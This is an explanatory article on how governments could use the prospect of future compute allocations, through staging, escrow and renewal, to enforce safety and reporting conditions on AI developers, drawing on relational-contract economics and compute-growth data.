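# Future compute allocations as leverage over AI developers

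## State-provided compute and the conditions that outlast it

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The largest models need more compute than most universities and young companies can afford, and several governments now supply some at public expense. These governments can attach conditions, such as a report on the work, safety tests on the finished model, protection of the model against theft, or publication.

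Developers must meet many of the conditions on state-provided compute after they have used it up, when the state has nothing left to take back. The state could give later compute only to developers that kept the conditions of their earlier grant. Whether that deters a breach depends on what the developer gains by breaking a condition, how badly it needs the next grant, and whether it believes the state will refuse it.

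### Why developers need compute and how states supply it

A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. In training, the developer runs large amounts of text, images or other data through the model, and the computer adjusts the weights a little each time to improve the model's predictions. Training is the most compute-intensive part of development, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which reports that the compute behind notable models had grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling about every six months. Developers pay for it because performance on the training task rises fairly predictably with the compute used. Training Google's 2022 language model PaLM kept thousands of chips busy for more than 64 days, which would cost $9 million to $23 million at cloud prices,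 according to *Future of Compute Review* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022), a submission to a British government inquiry.

Developers still need compute after they finish training a model. A single answer takes little compute, but a popular service produces many answers, and Sastry and colleagues report that most AI compute goes into running models.

States supply compute by several routes. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) mapped them for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drawing on interviews with more than twenty policymakers and experts. The traditional route is time on a public supercomputer. Britain's AI Research Resource, for example, runs on two clusters, Dawn and Bristol's Isambard-AI. Other governments subsidise GPUs that researchers or companies rent from commercial cloud providers. India does this for approved users, and some programmes issue vouchers to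 spend with a cloud provider. A state can also hand over the chips themselves.

Who can cut off the developer's access depends on how the state provides the compute. On a public supercomputer, the provider (the state body that grants the compute) can do it directly. With rented GPUs, the cloud company controls access, so the provider needs a contract that obliges the company to act. If the chips are in the developer's own building, the provider can't cut off access unless the hardware has a built-in off switch.

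### One grant, from award to finished model

Suppose a provider awards a start-up one million GPU hours on a public supercomputer over six months. A GPU hour is one chip working for one hour, so this equals about 230 chips running day and night. The size is realistic, because Britain's *AI open access call* of 2026 offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI over six or twelve months, without any accompanying funding.

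The start-up accepts the terms, loads its data and code onto the machine, and spends a few weeks on small trials before starting the main training run. Every few hours the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, so that a crash does not destroy the work. The run ends in the fifth month. The staff refine and test the model and copy the weights to their own storage. The account then closes.

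While the run lasts, the provider can enforce a condition by stopping the job or suspending the start-up's account. It can require the start-up to stick to the approved project, keep outsiders off the account, submit progress reports, or ask permission before moving to a bigger model. The British call already lets the state pause a project, though to make room for urgent national needs rather than to enforce conditions like these.

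This power has two weaknesses. First, a provider can punish only what it detects. It knows how many chips a user has occupied and for how long, and the flow of internet traffic helps it tell training from running a finished model. But Sastry and colleagues point out that the chips receive only very low-level instructions, from which the purpose of the work is hard to infer. Second, the threat weakens as the start-up uses up its hours. If the start-up uses its allocation evenly, after five months the provider can withhold at most a sixth of it, and a start-up that has copied its latest checkpoint can try to finish the job elsewhere.

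Other conditions only begin to bite when the machines have stopped.

| Condition | When it falls due | How the provider could learn of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Final report | A fixed date after the grant | No report arrives, or a poor one |
| Safety tests on the finished model | Before release, or on a fixed date | Outside testers get no access, or find problems that the developer left out |
| Publication of the model or the findings | A fixed date | Anyone can look |
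| Security of the weights | For as long as the model is worth stealing | An inspection, or a leak |
| Notice of incidents | Whenever something goes wrong | News of the incident arrives from somebody else |

The conditions in the table differ in how easily a provider can verify them, which matters for any scheme that ties later compute to compliance. A provider can check once that a report or publication has been delivered, but the duty to keep weights secure is ongoing. A developer may guard the weights well for a year and then become careless, and the provider may find out only when the weights appear online. The duty to disclose incidents is even harder to enforce, because a developer that successfully hides an incident leaves no evidence that it broke the duty.

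The main public benefit of the European Union's Large AI Grand Challenge was due after the winners had used their compute allocation. According to CORDIS, the EU's research information service, the winners had twelve months to train a model with at least 30 billion weights. They shared 8 million GPU hours on two public supercomputers. LUMI, which operates one of the machines, said the organisers expected the winners to release their models under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish their findings "after this period".

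### Why the provider cannot take used compute back

A state can repossess a machine it has lent or demand repayment of a loan, but it cannot take back computing time that a developer has already used to train a model. A court may order the developer to pay for that time, if the developer has the money.

Once the training is done, the developer still holds the file of weights. According to Heim and Anderljung, BLOOM, an openly released language model of 2022 with 176 billion weights, needed about 350 gigabytes of memory to run, which a single specialised server costing some $200,000 could supply. A developer can therefore take a model that was trained on a supercomputer, carry it away on a few disks and run it elsewhere on much smaller hardware. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, so even if the developer agreed to delete the model after a breach, the provider would have trouble checking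 that no copy survived.

A contract can preserve some of the provider's leverage after training by keeping the weights on the provider's servers. *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022) proposes that a planned American programme host models itself and let outsiders use them through an API, which accepts questions and returns answers without releasing the weights. If the terms also forbade downloads, the provider could still cut off the developer's access once training ended. A company whose main asset is the model would be giving up a lot, and the submission concedes that developers may prefer to keep control of their own models. The arrangement looks better suited to academic projects than to commercial ones.

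The developer still needs compute to serve its users, and it will probably want more to train a successor. The provider can use that need as leverage by threatening to cut future allocations, but the threat gives it no control over the finished model.

### Staging, renewal and compute in escrow

The provider in the example could have used a staged allocation, splitting the million hours into four parts of 250,000 and releasing each later part after reviewing the one before. The developer would know the full amount from the start, but the provider would put only a quarter at risk at a time. Renewal is a looser arrangement in which the provider grants another allocation after the developer finishes one, whether or not the provider had promised to do so.

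Staging alone does not cover the duties in the table. If the developer needs all four parts to finish the model, the provider will have released the fourth before the final safety tests are due. To give the developer a reason to complete those tests, the provider has to keep some compute for later, for instance 250,000 hours for improving or running the model, which the developer receives when an outside tester has confirmed the results. Compute in escrow is later compute of this kind, which the provider has already reserved or paid for and releases only when the developer meets stated conditions. The term comes from commerce, where a third party holds money or documents until buyer and seller have both done what they agreed.

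The comparison is imperfect because nobody can store computing time. A chip left idle on Tuesday can't work twice as fast on Wednesday to make up for it, so an escrow has to hold something other than computing time.

The provider can reserve capacity for a developer, say 200 chips for three months of the following year. The developer can see that the chips exist, which makes the offer believable. If the developer breaks a condition, the provider gives the slot to someone else. However, the chips may sit idle when a review runs late. For the same problem in a much larger reserve, Sastry and colleagues suggest letting other, less risky users work on the chips in the meantime. They also warn that chips in a reserve lose value as newer ones come out.

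Prepaid credit with a cloud company avoids idle machines, because a developer can save credit for later but can't save unused computing time. But the number of hours that $2 million of credit buys depends on current prices, and the credit is only useful if the company has chips free when the developer wants them. Demand has at times been so high that even very rich companies waited months or years for large orders.

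The third possibility is a binding commitment, a contract or law that obliges the state to supply compute later if the developer complies. The state sets aside no chips or cash in advance, which makes the commitment cheap but also rather weak, because governments change their minds about computing budgets. Davies and Vipra recount how Britain halted its investment in a supercomputer that would have cost around £900 million, drew protests from industry and researchers, and soon afterwards announced new commitments. A developer that has watched this may wonder whether it will receive the promised compute if it complies.

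Somebody must also decide when to release the compute. The provider can decide alone, but it would then be judging a dispute in which it is a party. A cloud company is worse placed to judge, because it earns money by selling access; Sastry and colleagues would have public rules settle the question and the company carry out the decision. An independent auditor or a safety institute could certify that the developer has met the conditions. A more elaborate version would give several bodies cryptographic keys and start the chips only when all of them had signed. Sastry and colleagues sketch such a shared "start switch" for dangerous training runs, and it could in principle control the release of escrowed compute too. They call the idea speculative and note that every key-holder would gain a veto and would need to know sensitive details of the project to use it sensibly.

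One proposal for chips on the developer's own premises is a licence stored on the chip, which a regulator would renew periodically. If the licence lapsed, the chip would slow down or stop. This would restore the ability to cut off compute remotely, but the researchers who described the licence considered such mechanisms unproven at the time of writing, and a hacker who learned to use the off-switch could also disable the chips.

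### Where the idea comes from

The first proposals called for more scrutiny of projects that received more compute. Heim and Anderljung, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, made this recommendation in the comments already mentioned, which they sent to the American programme in June 2022. A small project would describe its plans, sign a code of conduct and accept spot checks. A large one would go through a longer review, with outside audits or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and a policy on publication and use. They repeated the recommendation to the British inquiry that August.

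In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues wrote that the inquiry's March 2023 report had only one short paragraph on the risks of compute-intensive AI and no practical recommendation for addressing them, which they called a missed opportunity. They asked for tiered access to the planned AI Research Resource, under which users who wanted larger amounts of compute would have to demonstrate responsible use or open their systems to outside review. GovAI published the proposal, but its page attributes the views to the five signatories, one of whom worked at OpenAI.

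Tiered access sets what a developer must do to receive a grant of a given size. The four-page response does not address a developer that passes the review, trains its model and then neglects its duties. Sastry and colleagues came closer to that problem in February 2024. They sorted the uses of compute in governance into visibility (knowing who is building what), allocation (steering resources towards some projects and away from others) and enforcement (responding when someone breaks a rule). They observed that withholding compute can combine allocation and enforcement. They also mention in passing that regulators could cut a developer's supply "as a penalty for past violations", but do not work out when the penalty would deter anyone.

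The same paper contains a fuller design for conditional release, with a different aim. A government, or several together, would buy most of the supply of advanced chips and review the state of AI safety every six months or so. After a bad review, it might fill only half of each order and keep the rest until at least the next review. This would slow the whole field, including careful developers, so it would give no single developer much reason to behave well. A caution in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary for GovAI by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, applies to any such lever. As algorithms and chips improve, a developer needs less compute to reach a given level of ability, so control over compute loses some of its force.

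Since then governments have moved faster to supply compute than to develop sanctions. Davies and Vipra found in 2025 that most of the jurisdictions they studied were exploring conditions on use, most often open publication or a particular licence. They recommended adding safety tests and responsible-AI requirements, and judged that specific mechanisms "remain underdeveloped". Britain has committed £1 billion to expand its AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030, according to the OECD's entry on the *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026). This would give it more future compute to promise or refuse.

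The bluntest threat to withdraw compute came in a private deal. In May 2026 Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX, which was leasing a data centre to the AI company Anthropic, could take the capacity back if Anthropic's models did things that "harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that the press release contained no such clause. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm. The length of the lease may matter more than any clause about harm. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* describes a base term of 180 days, with cancellation at 90 days' notice after that, so SpaceX could end the supply without proving harm.

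EuroHPC JU (2026), the EU's supercomputing body, announced the Frontier AI Grand Challenge in February 2026. It gives a single project up to 2.5% of the body's total computing capacity for a year. The European Commission has since picked a consortium named EUROPA, whose model is to be openly available. South Korea instead chose a staged competition for GPUs, which began in 2025.

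## When the prospect of another allocation deters a breach

Suppose the start-up with a million GPU hours has finished its model and has promised to let outside testers examine it before release. The tests would take three months, and a competitor is about to launch. The start-up weighs what it would gain by skipping the tests against what it would lose if the provider refused its next application.

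Economists call an agreement self-enforcing when the parties keep it without a court forcing them to, because they want the relationship to continue. Most of the theory concerns buyers and sellers, but the same calculations apply to compute allocations with few changes.

### The condition, step by step

The gain from breach, G, is what the start-up gets by skipping the tests, minus any fine or loss of customers it expects. It saves the fees, gets three months of extra sales and perhaps avoids an awkward result. The renewal value, V, is what its position is worth if it receives the next allocation. The outside option, O, is what its position is worth if the provider refuses and it has to rent chips elsewhere or make do with fewer. If refused, the start-up loses V − O, which can be small even when the allocation is large.

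A developer may avoid that loss after a breach or suffer it despite complying. The other terms measure the probability of the loss in each case and the delay before the next award.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the provider detects a breach before it decides on renewal | 0.6 |
| f | Chance that the provider wrongly finds a compliant developer in breach | 0.1 |
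| w | Chance that the provider refuses renewal after finding a breach, rightly or wrongly | 0.8 |
| q | Chance that promised compute actually arrives | 0.9 |
| d | Discount factor: what one dollar at the next award is worth to the developer today | 0.9 |
| V | Renewal value | 100 |
| O | Outside option | 40 |

Take a developer that complies. The provider wrongly finds it in breach with chance f and then refuses renewal with chance w, so the developer avoids refusal with chance 1 − fw. The compute must also arrive, which makes its overall chance of receiving the next allocation (1 − fw)q. For a developer that breaches, the same reasoning gives (1 − pw)q. Subtracting the second from the first leaves (p − f)wq, the amount by which compliance improves the developer's chances. Multiply that by V − O, the value at stake, and by d, because the developer has to wait for it. The developer complies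 when

d(p − f)wq(V − O) ≥ G.

The probabilities in this formula are the developer's own estimates, so a provider that intends to refuse another allocation after a breach will not deter one if developers expect it to relent.

False findings weaken the threat because a developer that may lose its renewal anyway has less to protect by complying. If p equals f, the provider's findings carry no information about conduct, and no prize is large enough to deter a breach. An appeal procedure that clears wrongly accused developers strengthens the threat because it lowers the risk only for compliant developers. Only breaches that the provider discovers before it decides on renewal count toward p, so a theft does not count if the stolen weights surface two years later.

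*Relational Incentive Contracts* (Malcomson, 2010), a survey of the theory, gives a similar condition. A supplier delivers the agreed quality if its discounted future gain from the relationship is at least the cost of delivery divided by the chance of a check, minus any bonus. If there are no false findings, and refusal and delivery are both certain, the compute condition becomes d(V − O) ≥ G/p, which is Malcomson's condition without the bonus.

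### A worked example

Put the values in units of $100,000, so that the start-up's position is worth $10 million with the next allocation and $4 million without it. If it complies, it receives the allocation with a chance of (1 − 0.08) × 0.9, about 83%. If it skips the tests, the chance is still (1 − 0.48) × 0.9, or about 47%. A breach therefore costs it 36 percentage points of a $6 million advantage, which is $2.16 million at the next award and about $1.94 million today. In the table's units,

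0.9 × (0.6 − 0.1) × 0.8 × 0.9 × (100 − 40) ≈ 19.4.

The threat deters only breaches worth less than a third of the $6 million at stake. If detection were perfect, there were no false findings, and both refusal and delivery were certain, it would deter breaches worth up to $5.4 million.

Now suppose a cloud company offers the start-up a good deal that raises its outside option from 40 to 90. The limit falls to about 3.2, or $324,000, because the start-up no longer needs the provider's allocation much, even though that allocation is as large as before.

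If O is again 40 but the provider is known for leniency, with w at 0.2, the limit falls to about 4.9. A start-up would then put its chance of receiving the next allocation at 79% if it breached and 88% if it complied. A three-month lead over a competitor could easily be worth more than $486,000.

Because the terms multiply, doubling any one of w, q or V − O doubles the largest breach that the threat deters. Better checks also raise this limit. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 increases it from 19.4 to 31.1, while raising f from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts it from 19.4 to 11.7. The formula assumes that the developer cares only about average outcomes. A small company that would go bankrupt without renewal may fear refusal more than the formula implies, and a well-funded one may treat it as an ordinary business risk.

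### When renewals have no end date

So far the developer has looked only one award ahead. Suppose the provider renews every year with no end date, and state compute leaves the developer better off by r each year than its best alternative would. Assume also that the provider detects every breach, refuses every violator for good, and neither makes mistakes nor breaks promises. A breach today then costs the developer r next year, r the year after, and so on. In today's money the loss is dr + d²r + d³r + …, which adds up to dr/(1 − d). The developer complies when

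dr/(1 − d) ≥ G.

If d is 0.9, the sum is nine times r, so an advantage of $1 million a year deters breaches worth up to $9 million. The same advantage in a single renewal deters breaches worth only up to $900,000. If d is 0.5, the endless series is worth only r. A start-up with six months of cash left may well discount next year that steeply, and the promise of a long relationship will then do little to restrain it. The sum assumes that no award is known in advance to be the last, because the provider has nothing left to withhold after the last award.

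Mistakes do far more damage here than in a single round. Suppose a wrongful refusal or a failure to deliver also ends the relationship for good. With the example's values, a compliant developer has only an 83% chance of staying in the programme after each round, so its place is worth r/(1 − 0.9 × 0.828), or about 3.9r. A breach puts 0.324 of that value at risk, which is the product d(p − f)wq. An advantage of $1 million a year therefore deters breaches worth up to about $1.27 million, not $9 million. Much of a long relationship's deterrent effect depends on developers' confidence that good conduct will keep them in it.

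### What the theory of self-enforcing contracts proved

*A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) states the general rule that a party ends a relationship if and only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of continuing. No third party judges breaches or sets penalties. Telser applied the rule to a buyer and a seller and derived limits on the sequence of prices that keeps them trading.

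Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out what it takes to stop a firm from selling poor goods as good ones. Buyers in their model cannot judge quality before they pay, but they freely share everything they learn, and they all stop buying from a firm that has cheated once. Even so, a firm cheats if it sells at the ordinary competitive price, because that price only just covers the cost of making good products and leaves the firm no future profit to lose.

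Klein and Leffler proved that a firm keeps its promise if and only if it would lose more in future profits by cheating than it would gain. For that to hold, the price must be far enough above the costs the firm could recover elsewhere. They likened this premium to "protection money" that buyers pay for honest performance.

In Klein and Leffler's model, a higher price makes honesty more valuable, but it also raises the profit from cheating, because the cheat collects the higher price too. They found that a price high enough to deter cheating still exists unless the cheat can expand output enormously. At a real interest rate of 5%, the increase would have to exceed twenty times the honest output. Larger compute allocations similarly raise V, but a developer that has already received one holds a more capable model and may gain more by releasing it untested. No comparable result shows that V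 would always outweigh that gain.

Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, added hidden information and hidden effort, and showed that the best self-enforcing contract can often keep the same terms in every round. When the buyer cannot observe effort directly, the contract needs only two levels of pay. This is an argument for compute providers to use a simple rule that stays the same from one award to the next. The analogy is loose, though, because Levin's parties can pay each other money, while a computing programme mostly has computing time to give.

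### The premium and what it costs

If the provider sold compute at the market price on market terms, V would equal O and refusing another allocation would not harm the developer. The provider's leverage comes from the advantage the developer would lose by going elsewhere. Malcomson calls this advantage a rent and shows that no self-enforcing contract can last without one.

A subsidy creates the rent directly. Rearranging the condition gives the smallest sufficient premium:

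V − O ≥ G / [d(p − f)wq].

With the example's values, deterring a breach takes about $3.09 of premium for each dollar the developer would gain from it. To deter a breach worth $3 million, state compute would have to leave the start-up about $9.3 million better off than its alternative. If the provider raised its detection rate from 0.6 to 0.9, about $5.8 million would be enough. Better auditing can therefore replace some of the premium, and may be cheaper, because the provider pays the premium to every developer in the programme, including those that would have complied anyway. A premium worth a dollar to the developer may cost the provider more or less than a dollar, depending on whether the provider has spare chips.

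However, many programmes already give compute away free or well below cost for reasons of science or industrial policy, so recipients already get a premium that they would lose if their allocation were not renewed. Making renewal depend on past conduct would mean checking that conduct and occasionally losing a useful project, but it might not require a larger subsidy.

Malcomson lists other sources of rent: investments that are useful only inside the relationship, delays in finding another partner, and other partners' unwillingness to deal with someone whose last relationship ended badly. A developer that spends months tuning its software to one supercomputer has made such an investment, and a queue for commercial chips creates a similar delay. The third source exists only if cloud companies or other governments learn of the breach and care about it, and outsiders often cannot tell a breach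 from an ordinary end to the relationship.

Klein and Leffler treat assets that the owner cannot resell as a form of collateral. In one example, a franchiser owns or leases the land on which the franchisee builds, so the franchisee loses its fixtures if the franchiser evicts it. They note that this arrangement also tempts the franchiser to cheat the franchisee. A developer that has tied its work closely to a government computer faces the same danger, because the provider could later change the terms.

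The provider can also choose when to give the premium. *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray, 2002) studies a principal that can bind itself to the current deal and an agent that can walk away from it. Every efficient sequence of agreements eventually reaches terms as favourable to the agent as any such sequence allows. Applied to compute, the result favours modest early allocations and better ones later, when the developer has more to lose from past misbehaviour. Malcomson adds that the result holds only without discretionary bonuses. A provider that gave a bonus after verified tests could promise less in future allocations, but the developer would have to trust it to deliver the bonus.

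A ministry will keep a promise of compute it could use elsewhere only while it values the developer's future work enough. The same reasoning applies in Malcomson's model, where the buyer pays a promised bonus only if it expects to gain at least as much from continuing the relationship. In *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012), a principal with bargaining power and private knowledge of its alternatives wants to make them look worse than they are, so that it can promise strong incentives and then break the promise. A ministry with better uses for its chips than it admits would be in that position. Developers who suspect this will put q well below one.

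### Recent models of repeated grants

The condition treats w as given, but a provider chooses whether to refuse, and refusing can hurt the provider too. It may lose a promising national project or leave machines idle. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) presents a game among users, developers, regulators and commentators in which punishing unsafe developers lowers the regulator's payoff. With such losses possible, it is unclear why a provider would carry out the threat.

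*Reputation and Delegated Public Spending* (Ablyatifov and Lukyanov, 2025) models a grant administrator that repeatedly advances money to the same agency and cannot bind itself to any future decision. The agency is either committed to its projects or strategic, in which case it diverts the money when it gains by doing so. The administrator can withhold the advance, pay it unchecked, or pay it with an audit programme that inspects the project with a fixed probability. Under the audit programme, a strategic agency carries out its project when the chance of inspection multiplied by the discounted future value of a clean inspection is at least the money it could divert. This is the deterrence condition with no false findings and an outside option of zero.

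It is in the administrator's own interest to stop paying once it discovers a diversion, because the discovery proves that the agency is strategic and the administrator expects nothing useful from it afterwards. This reasoning applies less well to many breaches of compute conditions. A late safety report may reveal only that a small company was short of staff, and the provider may still expect good work from it. The provider would then give up something of value by refusing another allocation, and the developer knows this.

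In the equilibrium that Ablyatifov and Lukyanov construct, cheaper audits make the administrator better off but can reduce the number of projects that agencies deliver in the long run. This is because the administrator demands a better reputation before it relaxes its checks, and fewer strategic agencies reach it. Suppose an agency starts with a reputation of 0.5, meaning that the administrator sees a 50% chance that it is committed. If an audit costs a fifth of a project's benefit, the agency has a 62.5% chance of keeping its funding in the long run. If the audit costs half as much, that chance drops to about 56%. Better detection at the same audit cost raises delivery without changing the chance of continued funding.

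This model fits compute poorly in assuming that the strategic agency earns nothing from honest work. The agency therefore behaves under audit only because it expects later advances that nobody audits. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 60% chance of inspection, about 19% of the advances to a trusted agency go unaudited, and a strategic agency diverts all of those. A developer profits from using compute honestly, so its provider does not need to leave some allocations unaudited to give it a reason to comply.

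*Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines an employer that cannot pay large bonuses, much like a computing programme with little cash to offer. The employer reviews a worker once, partway through a project. The review adds nothing if the employer can pay enough at the end, but when the cap on pay is tight, the chance to continue on good terms becomes a reward, and a review can make high effort possible where a final payment alone could not.

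Under this cap, the best policy has up to four outcomes, rather than Levin's two levels of pay. The worst performers lose the job without pay, the next group continues under a hard standard, and better performers continue under an easier one. In some cases, the best performers receive the full prize at once and do no further work. A compute provider could copy the middle outcomes by renewing a developer it has doubts about on stricter terms, instead of choosing between full renewal and refusal.

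Cetemen and colleagues also identify a trade-off in when to hold a review. An early review rests on little evidence, but a late one leaves little future work to offer or withhold. In the compute condition, waiting increases p − f but reduces V − O. In their model, a review very soon after the start does more harm than good, and choosing the date at random can help. They assume that the employer keeps its word and that the worker has no outside option, so their results don't show how a broken promise or an outside option would change the best date.

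### What models of AI development add

Research on AI subsidies has mostly examined how cheaper inputs change what developers do, rather than whether the prospect of another allocation deters a breach. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, at a cost to the regulator. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses a subsidy on each unit of model use over two periods and distinguishes it from public programmes that provide access to computing.

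*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models compute directly. Competing developers buy compute at a given price and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance, and a disaster harms everyone. No simple formula solves the equations, so the researchers solved them by computer for many combinations of values. They describe their claims as robust observations about the model rather than strict mathematical results.

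Cheaper compute for everyone can make the outcome less safe. Let α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with compute, and let θ measure how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Among identical developers, a higher price improves safety if and only if θ > α/β. If safety and performance grow equally fast, cheaper state compute reduces safety when θ > 1.

A very large subsidy to a single developer puts rivals so far behind that the favoured developer can concentrate on safety, and a safe outcome becomes almost certain. This result depends on the developer caring only about winning. A developer that also values performance for its own sake might keep pursuing it despite its lead. Smaller subsidies can make a safe outcome less likely.

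These findings create a problem for a provider that threatens to refuse renewal. If a large subsidy has reduced competitive pressure, withdrawing it could bring rivals back into contention and push every developer to cut corners on safety. The provider might hesitate to punish the developer it had subsidised most, and w would fall. Jensen and colleagues do not analyse that case, because their developers choose once and receive compute without conditions. They suggest later work on contracts that exchange a compute discount for a promised level of safety, and on competition over several periods.

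*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) includes promises and penalties in its model. Two teams race over about a hundred rounds for a large prize. Working safely costs more and takes longer, while working unsafely risks a disaster that wipes out the team's winnings. The teams belong to a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever does best. When unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, private and collective interests conflict if the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range, risk-taking is good for society in the model.

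Han and colleagues modelled a race in which both teams can first pledge to work safely. If one breaks a joint pledge, its opponent or an outside institution slows it down. They compared this with penalties for all unsafe work. Strong general penalties suppressed risk-taking even where it was beneficial in the model. Voluntary pledges avoided that effect and reduced unsafe work across much of the range where interests conflict. When a rival had to give up too much of its own speed to punish a breach, some teams made pledges and broke them.

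Slowing a team down is a fair stand-in for taking away its compute. But in this model the penalty arrives during the race, and the punisher notices every violation and always acts on it (p = 1, f = 0 and w = 1 in the deterrence condition). A refused renewal comes later and is less certain, perhaps after the developer has released its AI system and collected the prize. Players who never pledge also escape punishment, as would a developer that buys its own chips and never applies for the state's.

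## How one large grant or a known last stage removes the incentive

Suppose a provider's compute would leave a start-up 100 better off than renting chips elsewhere, in units of $100,000 as before. The provider can hand it all over at once or in four stages worth 25 each. After each stage, the start-up can gain 15 by breaking a condition, for instance by skipping a safety test. For simplicity, assume that the provider detects every breach and then refuses all further compute.

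| After stage | Value still to come | Gain from breach | Does the start-up comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 15 | Yes |
| 2 | 50 | 15 | Yes |
| 3 | 25 | 15 | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | 15 | No |

A start-up that receives all 100 at once starts in the position shown in the bottom row. The threat stops working once the developer knows that no further allocation will follow, which is called the last-allocation problem. Staging confines this problem to the end of the grant, when the tests on the finished model are due.

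The table also overstates the provider's leverage. With the probabilities from the earlier worked example, the start-up's expected loss from a breach is only 32.4% of what it stands to lose. If each review decides the whole remainder, the expected loss is about 24 after stage 1, 16 after stage 2 and 8 after stage 3. The start-up then gains by skipping the test after stage 3 too, although the provider still holds a quarter of the grant.

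The EU's one-year award under the Frontier AI Grand Challenge is close to a single large grant. In return, EuroHPC JU wants a model with a capacity of at least 400 billion parameters. According to *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*, an announcement by the Italian supercomputing centre Cineca, applicants had to have already built models with more than 100 billion parameters. Such applicants probably have other ways to get compute. After the year ends, the prospect of more public compute can restrain the winner only if it expects and wants another award.

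### Whether the failure spreads backwards

Both sides can foresee that the start-up will break the condition after stage 4. If the provider would rather keep the last 25 than give them to a developer about to break a condition, it will withhold stage 4. The start-up can foresee this, so it expects nothing more after stage 3 and breaks the condition then. The provider foresees that as well and withholds stage 3. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, rules out stage 2 and then stage 1.

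A provider might release stage 4 even though it expects a breach, because it wants the research or a national language model anyway. Those reasons apply equally if the start-up has already committed a breach in stage 3, so the prospect of losing stage 4 gives it little reason to comply. A start-up that skipped its tests can point out that the ministry still wants the model. The threat works only if the provider would refuse stage 4 to a violator but release it to a compliant developer, even though it expects both to behave the same way in that stage.

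The provider can make its threat to refuse compute credible by adopting a rule that makes violators ineligible and that officials cannot waive, so that refusal becomes routine. A breach can also make refusal worthwhile by exposing the developer as an opportunist, as in Ablyatifov and Lukyanov's model. Suppose the provider gains 10 if the developer complies in the last stage and loses 20 if it breaches. The provider should then release the compute for that stage only if it sees at least a two-thirds chance that the developer keeps its promises whatever the incentives. One detected breach cuts that chance to zero, so even an opportunist has a reason to comply until the last stage.

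Uncertainty about which stage is last can also preserve the incentive. If the start-up thinks after stage 4 that there is a 60% chance of one further stage of 25, that is enough to deter a breach worth 15. But budgets have published end dates, so a provider can't keep the last stage uncertain for long. A developer may also stop needing allocations. A start-up that expects a takeover by a company with its own data centres has no use for the next public grant, whatever the provider has promised.

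### What growth in compute changes

Each new model usually needs more compute than the last, so it is unrealistic to assume equal allocations over a long relationship. If each allocation is *a* times the one before and the next is N, the earlier ones were N/a, N/a², N/a³ and so on. When *a* is greater than 1, their sum approaches N/(a − 1), so the past total is about a third of the next allocation if *a* is 4 and about equal to it if *a* is 2. When *a* is 1, the past total keeps growing, and after ten allocations it is ten times the next.

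The comparison matters because a developer often gains from a breach in proportion to what it has already built, while the provider can withhold only what comes next. Suppose the developer gains g for each unit of compute received so far and values the next allocation at v per unit above its alternative. With certain detection and refusal, it complies when

v(a − 1) ≥ g.

At *a* = 4, a breach is worthwhile only if g is more than three times v. With the worked example's probabilities, that multiple drops from 3 to 0.97, so the threat is only moderately strong even when growth is fast.

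Estimates of *a* depend on whose compute one measures. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, shows that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same figure for the most compute-intensive models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

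*AI Sovereignty* (2026) calculates that the median training compute of notable models rose only 1.35-fold from 2024 to 2025. It had risen 48-fold the year before. These swings probably reflect changes in which models were listed as much as growth in any developer's needs, so the 1.35-fold figure is best treated as a low case.

The table assumes one allocation a year and a long history.

| What grows | Growth per year (*a*) | All past allocations as a multiple of the next |
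|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's computing power | 4 | 0.33 |
| World stock of AI compute | 3 | 0.50 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | 2.0 |
| Median training compute of notable models | 1.35 | 2.9 |

The row on chip performance per dollar may be the most relevant for a public provider. A ministry with a fixed budget can increase its allocations only as fast as that measure improves, which Epoch AI puts at 49% a year. To keep pace with frontier developers, it would also have to raise its spending, and the cost of frontier training has been rising 3.5-fold a year. If Britain's planned twentyfold expansion took five years, capacity would grow about 1.8-fold a year. A developer with a constant share of that capacity would eventually have received slightly more in total than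 it could expect in the next year.

Frontier developers' compute may also grow more slowly in the future. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they kept quadrupling their compute while the world total tripled, they would hold about 80% of it within five years, and after that their compute could grow little faster than the total. If the growth factor *a* falls from 4 to 3, the sum of past allocations rises from a third to a half of the next allocation.

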